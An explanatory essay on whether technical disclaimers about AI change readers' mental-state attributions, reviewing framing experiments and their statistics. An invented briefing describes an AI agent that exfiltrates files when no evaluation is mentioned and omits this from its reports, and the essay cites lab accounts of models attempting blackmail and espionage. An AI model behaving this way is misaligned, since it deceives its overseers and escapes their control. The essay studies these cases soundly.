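# Do technical disclaimers change how people reason about AI systems?

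## What is a mechanistic disclaimer, and what is it meant to prevent?

A mechanistic disclaimer is a statement, usually at the start of a text, that describes an AI system by its technical workings. For example, a writer may explain that a chatbot is a program that predicts text, then write a page later that it wanted or concealed something. The disclaimer is meant to let the writer use everyday psychological words without leading readers to conclude that the system has a mind like a person's. Whether this works is an empirical question about readers, separate from whether the human-like words are wrong. The second question was the subject of a public dispute in August 2026 over an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

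Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommended something close to a standing disclaimer. People who build or discuss these systems should repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work, Shanahan argued, because words such as "knows" and "believes" tempt them to see capacities that are not there. An invented briefing for a government department shows the usual pattern:

> The department is considering an AI system to manage its correspondence. The system is a neural network trained to predict text, and words like "wants" are shorthand. An outside laboratory ran the system as an office assistant with access to email and files. The staff told it to keep every file on the department's own servers. The system followed this instruction when the files mentioned an evaluation, but when they did not, it sometimes copied files to an outside server and left the copying out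 of its reports to its supervisor. The model realised it was being tested and hid its intentions. The department should weigh this before it signs a contract.

The fourth paragraph is close to what laboratories publish. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a laboratory's account of experiments in which models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. The laboratory attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not to confusion or error. It also added the caveat that it knew of no such case in real use. That caveat concerns where the behaviour has occurred, so a reader can accept it and still take "deliberate" literally.

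### What "trained to predict text" covers

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

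For a language model, the examples are text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the task is to predict what comes next. Shanahan gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". On this account, the user is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the vast body of human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. The model completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed in the same way, and nothing in the operation itself distinguishes fact from fiction. To make such a model hold a conversation, developers put it inside a larger program. In the simple arrangement Shanahan describes, the program inserts a few hidden lines of scripted dialogue between a person and a knowledgeable assistant before the user's question, and the model continues the script.

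The briefing's caveat covers that much but leaves out post-training, when developers adjust the weights again. They may train the model further on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward answers that pass a check, as in mathematics and programming. Shanahan held that fine-tuning with human feedback does not alter the basic point, and that remains right in one respect, since the model still produces text token by token. But the weights now reflect raters' preferences and the results of those checks, as well as which text is likely. A reader who takes "predicts text" to mean "imitates the average web page" will therefore misjudge how the model behaves.

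Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, and connect them to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the resulting "agents" as systems that pursue goals which users often set in ordinary language. The system in the briefing is one of these agents. A reader would be unlikely to guess from the briefing's first paragraph that the system can move files.

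Knowing a model's training task also doesn't tell us what has formed inside the network. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the experimenters altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. The paper also cautions that researchers may be able to read information out of a network that the network does not robustly use, and that even a working representation is not yet understanding in the human sense. A model "trained to predict text" may therefore have a good deal of internal structure, but its training does not guarantee any particular piece of it.

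### Five things a disclaimer may assert

The briefing's first paragraph contains one claim about machinery and one about vocabulary. Writers often add other claims or leave readers to add them. Each claim bears on a different conclusion a reader might draw from the briefing.

| What the writer asserts | Typical wording | Conclusion it blocks | Conclusion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | "It is a neural network trained to predict text." | It came to act this way as a person would, out of a human life and upbringing. | It acts differently when its files mention an evaluation. |
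| How the author uses words | "'Wants' is shorthand." | The author vouches for literal wishes and intentions. | The system has them anyway. |
| That the system has no experience | "It feels nothing." | It feared discovery, or suffered in the test. | It misled its supervisor. |
| That the matter is uncertain | "Nobody knows whether it has intentions." | Experts have settled the question, one way or the other. | Precautions are sensible. |
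| That outputs may be wrong | "Check what it tells you." | Its own reports of its actions are accurate. | It left out the copying on purpose. |

Only the top row is a mechanistic disclaimer in the strict sense. The others appear alongside it, and readers easily infer one from another. The most common such inference is probably from "it predicts text" to "it feels nothing", which needs a further premise. Kyle Fish, the first AI welfare researcher at the company Anthropic, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that training a model to predict the next token does not clearly rule out sophisticated mental capacities, since humans became conscious as a by-product of optimisation for something else. His argument concerns what the training task can rule out, and is not evidence that any system has experiences. In a survey of AI researchers that Freire and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave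 a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance that one would by 2034. A writer who denied that the systems of 2024 had experiences therefore agreed with most of the researchers surveyed, but could not derive that conclusion from how developers train the systems.

Denying that a system has experiences does not address the charge that it concealed something. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure, and deception falls under agency. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", says deception requires an agent to mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are. It advises caution with mentalistic terms wherever experimenters cannot establish both conditions. The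 laboratory in the briefing has evidence of misleading reports, but it has shown nothing about what the system represented when it produced them. The phrase "hid its intentions" obscures that missing evidence.

Shanahan thinks mentalistic shorthand is harmless when everyone understands it. When someone complains that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, the meaning is obviously that the watch hasn't been reset. "Hid its intentions" has at least two possible meanings. It may mean only that the reports omitted the copying, which readers already know from the third paragraph, or that the system had a plan and withheld it. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) uses the term "ambiguous anthropomorphism" for wording that describes a model correctly but that a non-expert could take as a claim about human capabilities. Freire and colleagues accept mentalistic shorthand on condition that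 its scope is explicit. A notice about "words like 'wants'", three paragraphs earlier, does not meet that condition for "hid".

Warnings about uncertainty and error can be poorly targeted. In the briefing, the laboratory observed the copying, so a general remark that "much remains unknown" would cast doubt on the best-supported sentence as well as the worst. There is also evidence that models are sensitive to tests. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A warning about error may apply to the laboratory's evidence as much as to the system's answers. If the staff wrote "realised" because the chain of thought contained a remark about being in a test, they relied on text that, as Freire and colleagues point out, may not faithfully describe the computation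 behind the model's behaviour.

### Why readers supply a mind

The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007), define anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents. Their theory has three factors: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the case ("elicited agent knowledge"), the motive to explain and predict what an agent does ("effectance"), and the desire for social contact. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, describes self-knowledge as the default concept people use to reason about a less familiar agent. It also links effectance to anxiety about uncertainty and to the importance of predicting correctly.

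On this theory, a mechanistic disclaimer works mainly on the first factor, by giving readers a way to think about the system other than as a person. It may do little for effectance. An official deciding on a contract wants to know what the system will do next month, and can predict almost nothing from "a neural network trained to predict text" but can readily make a prediction from "it hid its intentions". Social contact hardly matters to someone reading a briefing, but it may matter a great deal to someone who talks to the system every evening. For that person, the system's own wording is another trigger for anthropomorphism, in addition to anything journalists or laboratories write about it. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 examples of system output and identified 19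 types of expression that can make text seem human, including expressions of vulnerability.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) explained why the human-like description is so useful for forecasting. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what its designers built it to do, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This assumption can fail in conditions the clock was not designed for, such as being filled with liquid helium, and one must then return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts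 that it will act accordingly. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would lose its rook and does not want to.

Writers who call their psychological words shorthand often appeal to this idea, and Freire and colleagues present it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. In 1981 Dennett made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. A thermostat barely qualifies, because its links to the world are so limited. The lectern in Dennett's lecture room does not qualify. One could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but the prediction adds nothing to what everyone already knew.

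As with the lectern, a fair test of the briefing's wording is whether a mental term helps predict behaviour. "The system copies fewer files when the word *evaluation* appears" and "the system realised it was being tested" both fit the third paragraph. Only the second leads one to expect the same good behaviour after quite different hints, such as implausible email addresses or a company with no history. The laboratory could try those hints. If they produced the same behaviour, "realised" would have supported a prediction that the narrower sentence does not, whatever one thinks about experience. Otherwise, the word would add no more predictive power than attributing ambitions to the lectern.

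### Four outcomes a disclaimer might change

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the briefing's first paragraph affected the department's officials who read it. The researcher could ask what they believe about the system in general, such as whether it has a mind. The researcher could also measure mental-state attribution by asking them to rate how far the system is able to intend, remember or feel. Other options are to ask for predictions, such as whether the system will copy files on an ordinary working day, or to observe whether the officials sign the contract, demand further tests or support a rule against such purchases.

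Changing what people say they believe is the easiest kind of success for a disclaimer to achieve, and the least informative. The briefing has just given officials the answer, so they can repeat "it only predicts text" without having applied it to anything. Freire and colleagues note that users may keep responding to a system in human terms even when they know it is an AI. Misinformation researchers describe a similar pattern, the continued influence effect, in which people remember and accept a correction but still reason from the claim it corrected.

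The other measures also don't always change together. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made short videos based on Dennett's three stances. They measured attributions of 40 mental capacities separately from trust and, in a second experiment, from reliance on a model's answers. The video that presented language models as machines did not reduce viewers' attributions of mental capacities, but it did make viewers less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, an effect that the attribution scale alone would have missed.

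In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, summarised by Freire and colleagues, people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study was correlational, so it does not show that changing these attributions would change people's behaviour, but it casts doubt on whether a disclaimer denying that an AI has feelings would reduce reliance on it.

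A disclaimer can also change people's reasoning for the worse. The third paragraph of the briefing gives good reason to expect the system to behave worse when nothing in its files mentions an evaluation. An official might read the first paragraph, decide that a text predictor cannot hide anything, and therefore expect the system to behave the same in daily use as in the test. That official would score well on a questionnaire about anthropomorphism but would be wrong about how the files affect the system's behavior.

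## Does human-like wording change what readers believe about AI?

A disclaimer can protect readers from human-like wording only if that wording affects them. Testing this means measuring the framing effect, which is the difference that wording makes to readers' judgements when the facts stay the same. Critics of anthropomorphic language often assume that this effect is large. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a policy commentary from May 2026, cites headlines in which AI systems "scheme" and legislation in which software "makes" decisions, and warns that such language in policy can blur who is responsible.

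Experiments so far give limited support to the worry that human-like wording changes what readers believe about AI. The broadest experiments found little or no overall effect on readers' opinions of AI. A few others found effects on blame and trust, and none of the null results rules out a small effect.

### Matched passages about the same systems

The most direct test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen published in June 2026. They recruited 815 people in the United States, excluding anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Each person read one of five packets, which contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Two packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products.

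The two packets on each technology contained the same articles in different words. To make a passage more human-like, the experimenters chose verbs associated with human activity and had the AI system perform the action. They did the reverse to make a passage less human-like. For example, "AI is crafting content" could become "AI is being used to produce content", and a model that "thinks about" a problem could become one that "processes" it. Participants answered nine comprehension questions as they read, and the experimenters used the scores to screen out people who had not read properly.

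Everyone completed a survey before and after reading. It covered five topics:

- **Responsibility.** Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies.
- **Loss of control.** They rated statements such as one that people may become unable to turn advanced systems off.
- **Work.** They said whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would want it to take over those roles, and whether it would replace experts or human company.
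- **Safety testing.** They judged how far testing can prevent flaws, misuse and harm.
- **Societal impact.** They rated AI's effect on society from mostly negative to mostly positive.

These topics yielded 13 measures. For each, the framing effect is the average change among readers of the human-like packet minus the average change among readers of the plain one. On societal impact, for example, readers of each language-model packet became more positive by an average of 0.13 points, so the estimated framing effect was zero.

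An ordinary significance test is a poor tool for showing that an effect is absent, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

A value of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if wording makes no difference as if it does. Someone who started with even odds would now have odds of eight to one against an effect. Following convention, Hou and colleagues counted values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values between one third and 3 were inconclusive, and values below one third would have favoured an effect.

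| Measure | BF₀₁, both technologies | BF₀₁, language models only |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Replacement of human work, combined | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| AI as good as human teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 |
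| Societal impact | 8.2 | 6.6 |

With both technologies pooled, there was moderate evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, and the question about teachers' competence was inconclusive. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven measures. The six inconclusive ones included loss of control and the AI system's own responsibility, which critics of human-like wording worry about most. After adjusting for where each group started, readers of the human-like language-model packet agreed with the loss-of-control statements by about 0.12 of a point more than the comparison group. Critics would predict a difference in that direction, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

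A Bayes factor also depends on the effect sizes that researchers assume are plausible. Hou and colleagues assumed that effects would cluster around zero with a standard deviation of an eighth of the scale's width, which is half a point on a five-point scale. About a third of the effects they allowed for would be larger than half a point. When they halved the standard deviation, which is a fairer test of small effects, only two of the seven language-model results still had Bayes factors above 3. The experiment is therefore better evidence against large effects of wording than against small ones.

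### What the risk-focused articles changed

Ninety-seven participants read the fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". It contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning as he left Google, and the laboratory account of blackmail and corporate espionage discussed earlier. After reading it, participants rated AI's societal impact 0.40 points lower and the power of safety testing 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37. One reading session can therefore change opinions, at least when the articles contain alarming claims.

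Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that message content affected readers' views. Among 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's environmental effects made readers more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation.

Readers of the risk packet did not assign more or less responsibility to users and developers, and their views about the replacement of human work stayed much the same. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, even though the packet was about machines escaping control. A likely reason is that the survey used different, more extreme statements after reading than before. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 of a point in the other four groups but by only 0.14 among readers of the risk packet. Those readers probably did become more worried relative to the other groups,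 but a test confined to their own group could not detect it.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, once before reading and once after, and used a language model to count the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Readers of the risk packet used more of these phrases the second time. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the reported Bayes factor is 2.67, below the threshold for even moderate evidence. The second picture was also different from the first and might have prompted more such phrases. The comparison between the two language-model packets is more informative because both groups saw the same pictures. It gave strong evidence of no difference (a Bayes factor of about 18), so reading that a model "thinks" did not make people more likely to write that way.

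Hou and colleagues did not change the wording of the articles in the risk packet, so the packet combined frightening claims, a famous name and a good deal of human-like description. Because no participant read about the blackmail in plain words, the results don't show that facts matter and wording does not.

### Trust in products, and blame for harm

Critics of anthropomorphic marketing mention trust more than any other outcome. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested how wording affects trust with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products. Each participant saw one product of a pair described in human-like words and the other in technical words, and chose which to trust. For instance, a restaurant app might "understand" a diner's preferences or "create a model" of them. The researchers randomly chose which product got which wording, so differences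 in the products' appeal cancelled out across participants.

When choosing a product for their own use, participants picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51%). The share was almost the same when they judged which product would give its users better results. Preferences were stronger for some products. In the first survey, people favoured human-like descriptions of restaurant and investment apps but technical descriptions of military drones. When Inie and colleagues switched the kind of human-like language between products, participants still somewhat preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants, but the preference about drones disappeared. With so many comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a few such results.

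The descriptions also differed less than they could have, because each technical version removed only one kind of human-like language, such as words about thinking or words about biology, and could keep the other kinds. For example, the "technical" description of a driverless truck still included the phrase "never gets tired or distracted".

Participants' comments show a different problem that matters for mechanistic disclaimers. Readers who do not recognise AI under its technical name cannot apply what they know about it. One participant, who read a description that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", trusted the email assistant it described with personal data more than "any AI". Another thought a legal program would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, when the description had only renamed them "weighted networks".

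*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) did find an effect on trust, but mainly from machine-like language. The 862 participants in Germany read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot with words for warmth and empathy, words for precision and objectivity, or neither. In the risk version, machine-like words raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale compared with the article that used neither kind of wording. Warm words raised it by 0.28 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The machine-like words seem to have raised trust by strengthening an expectation that machines are systematic and accurate. "Precise" and "objective" are also compliments,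 so the experiment did not separate the effect of machine-like wording from that of praise. Still, a writer who replaces human-like terms with technical ones to reduce trust could increase it instead.

Studies of blame have produced the clearest positive findings. Psychologists already knew that grammar affects how people blame each other. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, recount an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which readers held a diner more liable for a fire if she "toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". Other researchers later replicated the result. Petersen and Almor applied the idea to a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the model as an agent that "tried" to give good advice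 based on what it "knew", and "made an error". The other described it as a tool that a company had designed and that generated a recommendation.

The 122 students in the analysis rated the AI's responsibility almost identically in the two versions, averaging 49.9 and 49.1 on a scale from 1 to 100. The reported effect depended on experience, as students with little experience of AI blamed it more when the story presented it as an agent, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version (72.1) than in the tool version (69.3). Their conclusion comes from a regression that includes the interaction with experience, so the coefficient for wording need not describe the average reader. The two stories also differ in more than grammar, since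 only one calls the advice an error and only the other makes the company the subject of its opening sentence.

This evidence is suggestive and comes from a small sample, but two other studies support it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports an experiment with about 320 people, some of whom read about an AI as an artist's tool and others as an artist. The second group saw the AI as more human-like and gave it more responsibility. Petersen's 2025 dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, found that wording that presents AI systems as agents led readers to give them more responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. Eye-tracking showed that this wording also made sentences pairing an AI with a verb for living things easier to process. The eye-tracking result concerns automatic reactions, which an opinion survey would miss.

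Whether people blame a company less when they blame its AI more may depend on how researchers ask the question. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a news summary of research by Joo, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. They blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Hou and colleagues used rankings without ties, which also force a trade-off and should make a shift easier to find, but they found no shift for companies.

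### Why the effects may look so small

A single session may be too short for human-like wording to change beliefs. The risk packet shows that opinions can change in that time, but people might absorb wording more slowly than claims. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89% had already used a chatbot, and most had presumably met human-like descriptions of AI many times, so a few pages with or without them would make little difference. *From tools to thieves* (2025) tracked public perceptions by collecting about 12,000 metaphors for AI over 12 months. Such data can reveal a trend, but cannot easily separate the influence of articles from that of people's own use of AI. If beliefs depend on repeated exposure, a disclaimer in one article would have to counteract many earlier descriptions.

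Prior knowledge might also make readers less suggestible. Petersen and Almor interpret their interaction this way, and cite two experiments by Kopp and colleagues in support. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when a text gave it a name and described it as waiting "patiently", but technology students did not. However, Silva Luna and colleagues, whose sample was seven times as large as Petersen and Almor's, found no reliable sign that people who scored higher on measures of AI attitudes, literacy and use were less sensitive to wording.

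A second explanation is that the language-model packets gave readers few occasions to wonder about a system's motives. They consisted of explainers, a feature about how little researchers understand the models, and a product announcement. Word choice may matter more in a sentence about wrongdoing, such as "it hid its intentions", than in one about crafting content. Silva Luna and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the chatbot's description affected trust in the risk article but hardly at all in the progress article.

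Both versions of the explainers also described how language models work, so every reader of the human-like packet got something close to a mechanistic disclaimer. Perhaps the human-like wording would have had an effect without this technical material. Hou and colleagues' design cannot rule this out, because no group read human-like passages without a technical explanation.

A third explanation is that the questions were too far removed from the supposed effect. Human-like wording should first change the mental states readers attribute to AI. Only then could it change their views about jobs or regulation, and much of the effect might be lost between the two steps. Hou and colleagues did not ask about mental states, whereas Chen and colleagues did in their video experiments. When participants in the art experiment answered a direct question about how human-like the AI was, the groups differed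 by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size. A difference of that size in the first judgement could easily have no detectable effect on opinions about society as a whole.

Finally, readers may understand the shorthand. People who read that a model "thinks about" a problem may take this to mean "processes" without effort, as they do when they read that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed. In that case the null results are correct, and there is no misunderstanding for a disclaimer to correct. The evidence cannot yet separate this explanation from the others, although it counts against the strongest claims about how much individual verbs influence readers.

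### How to measure a disclaimer's protection

A test of protection needs four groups of readers. Two read a text in plain or human-like wording without a disclaimer, and two read the same texts with one. Suppose that readers of the government briefing rate the system's capacity to form intentions from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 50 | 48 |
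| Human-like wording | 60 | 52 |
| Framing effect, F | 10 | 4 |

The share of the framing effect that the disclaimer removes is:

share removed = 1 − (F with disclaimer ÷ F without disclaimer) = 1 − 4/10 = 60%

Zero means no protection and 100% means complete protection. A negative value means the disclaimer made readers more sensitive to the wording. The groups with plain wording are essential because an experimenter who tested only the human-like text would see ratings fall from 60 to 52 and might credit the disclaimer with eight points of protection. But the disclaimer also lowered ratings of the plain text by two points, so part of its effect was to change opinions of the system in general.

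The share of the effect that the disclaimer removes is meaningless when F without the disclaimer is near zero. Suppose that wording makes no real difference, and chance produces an F of 0.5 without the disclaimer and 2 with it. The formula then gives −300%, as if the disclaimer had quadrupled the effect. If chance had produced −1 instead of 2, the formula would give 300%, as if the disclaimer had removed three times the effect. On most of Hou and colleagues' measures, the result of this calculation would mostly reflect chance.

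The difference between the two framing effects avoids this problem:

interaction = F without disclaimer − F with disclaimer = (60 − 50) − (52 − 48) = 6

Statisticians call this an interaction in a two-by-two design, because the effect of wording depends on whether the disclaimer is present. Dividing the interaction by the value of F without the disclaimer gives the share the disclaimer removes, 6/10. Unlike the share, the interaction remains stable when F is small, so an experimenter should report it first, with its margin of error.

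Silva Luna and colleagues' experiment provides a real example, with the article's slant in place of a disclaimer. Machine-like words raised trust by 0.48 in the risk article, but the progress article's optimistic slant reduced that effect by 0.48, to about zero. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction, the interaction between wording and slant, ran from 0.12 to 0.85, so even with 862 participants the true reduction might have been slight.

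Interactions need large samples because they accumulate the sampling error of four averages. With n people in each group, and ratings measured in standard deviations, the standard error of a simple difference between two groups is √(2/n). That of the interaction is √(4/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives:

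- simple difference: n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.2² = 392 per group, or 784 people in all
- interaction: n = 4 × 2.8² ÷ 0.2² = 784 per group, or 3,136 people in all

Even an interaction of 0.2 is optimistic, because the disclaimer would have to remove all of a framing effect of 0.2, or half of a framing effect of 0.4. If the framing effect is 0.2 and the disclaimer removes half of it, the interaction is 0.1, and the experiment needs 12,544 people.

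Most existing studies are small by this standard. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 systematic review, found mixed and often null results for human-like features in studies that averaged 197 participants. A sample of that size, split into two groups, can reliably detect only a simple difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Hou and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.3 for language models alone. They also tested an interaction, whether wording mattered more for language models than for recommendation systems, and nine of the 13 results were inconclusive.

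Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking the same question before and after reading. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves the required sample. It also makes sense to run the two groups without a disclaimer first, and to recruit the other two only after finding a text and question that produce a framing effect clearly above zero.

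## Does a technical explanation lower the mind people see in an AI?

In the invented example above, the disclaimer lowered readers' ratings from 50 to 48 even when the text was plain. This is the simplest effect a mechanistic disclaimer could have. A reader learns how the system works and sees less of a mind in it, even when the text has no human-like wording. An explanation that doesn't do this might still weaken the effect of later human-like wording, for instance by alerting readers that such wording is shorthand, but it wouldn't do so by changing what they think the system is.

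In the best experiments so far, a five-minute explanation of text prediction did not clearly lower how much mind people saw in an AI. Longer courses have had small and inconsistent effects. After one course, learners saw the system as more human-like. Learners in another course felt closer to the system afterward and thought it was more intelligent.

### Five minutes on next-word prediction

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 US adults for the first of their video experiments. All had no programming experience and rated their knowledge of AI as very limited or basic. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, a similar introduction and a passage on how models learn from data.

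The machine video expanded on the briefing's "trained to predict text". The narrator explained that a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the", the model uses words such as "favorite" and "summer" as clues, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and picks one of the most likely, perhaps "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covered what models are good for and how to word a request. The companion video described models as having personalities, empathy and compassion, compared talking to one with talking to a close friend, and concluded that they are "social and intelligent beings".

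Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The difference persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so these viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

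Chen and colleagues used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups, based on which ratings tended to go together. They called one group "emotional", although it also contained intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness. This group is therefore the most relevant to a phrase like "hid its intentions".

| Capacities | Average, other three groups | Average, companion video | Difference | Distance from the other groups' average to the bottom of the scale |
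|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (e.g. knowing, reasoning, remembering) | 4.47 | 5.00 | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| "Emotional" (e.g. intentions, beliefs, self-awareness) | 1.62 | 2.15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Physiological | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The machine video did not produce a comparable decrease. People who watched no video averaged 2.44 across all 40 capacities, while the machine and tool groups together averaged about 2.39, calculated from the published averages. Given the sampling error, the true difference could range from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a rise of about an eighth. A small reduction is therefore possible, but probably not one as large as the increase the companion video produced.

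Watching a video also made people surer of their answers. People who had seen any of the three videos rated their confidence at 4.95 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for those who had seen none. If this holds for the machine video, a technical explanation may make people more confident in their view of the system's mind without changing that view.

Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, who rated ten of the capacities, five cognitive and five from the "emotional" group. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the researchers found no reliable sign that any video's effect had changed.

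### What the machine video did change

The participants in the second experiment also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw an answer of about 100 words from a fictitious language model called Theta. By design, half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. A consistent answer was yes, with a description of the remains that divers can explore, while an inconsistent one was yes but then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

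Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The videos made no reliable difference to overall agreement, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. The groups did differ in how they responded to contradictions. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% when Theta was consistent to 62% when it was not, while among viewers of the machine video it fell from 87% to 57%.

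This is the best evidence that a mechanistic explanation can affect what people do. The video may have had this effect because it gave viewers reason to expect this kind of flaw. A program that picks likely words one at a time could easily contradict itself within a paragraph, which a knowledgeable person would rarely do. In the government briefing, an official who knew this might look more closely at a system report that conflicted with the file log, without changing their view of the system's intentions.

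The benefit has limits. Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as they were wrong, so rejecting them would not by itself have improved anyone's score. People in general also could not detect errors that had no visible signs. They agreed with 71% of Theta's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on reliance also comes from a single experiment with trivia questions, where mistakes had no consequences.

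### Why the ratings rose but did not fall

The ratings may have had little room to fall. This is clearly true of the physiological capacities, which almost everyone rated at the bottom of the scale, and partly true of the "emotional" ones. Their average of 1.62 means that at least 38% of the ratings were 1, and probably many more. But if the video had halved the distance between that average and 1, the average would have fallen by 0.31, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected that.

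How close people seem to the bottom of the scale also depends on the question. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that in an earlier survey of 300 Americans by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% saw some possibility that ChatGPT was self-aware or had conscious experience. Someone who rates a model's self-awareness as 2 out of 7 is near the bottom of Chen and colleagues' scale, but might well belong to that 67%. A disclaimer could move such people from "perhaps a little" to "none" while barely changing the average rating.

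A floor effect cannot explain why the technical explanation did not lower the cognitive ratings, which were nearly three and a half points above the bottom of the scale and fell in other circumstances. For the capacities that both experiments covered, the average cognitive rating was 5.58 in November 2024 and 5.22 in August 2025, although the researchers had screened the two samples slightly differently. In the second experiment, some people rated the capacities before answering the questions with Theta's help, and others did so afterwards. Those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings, both among viewers of the tool video (4.79 against 5.33) and among viewers of the companion video (5.41 against 5.83). These comparisons were exploratory, and there was no reliable difference across all groups combined, but they suggest that watching a system contradict itself can lower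 cognitive ratings even though explaining how it works did not.

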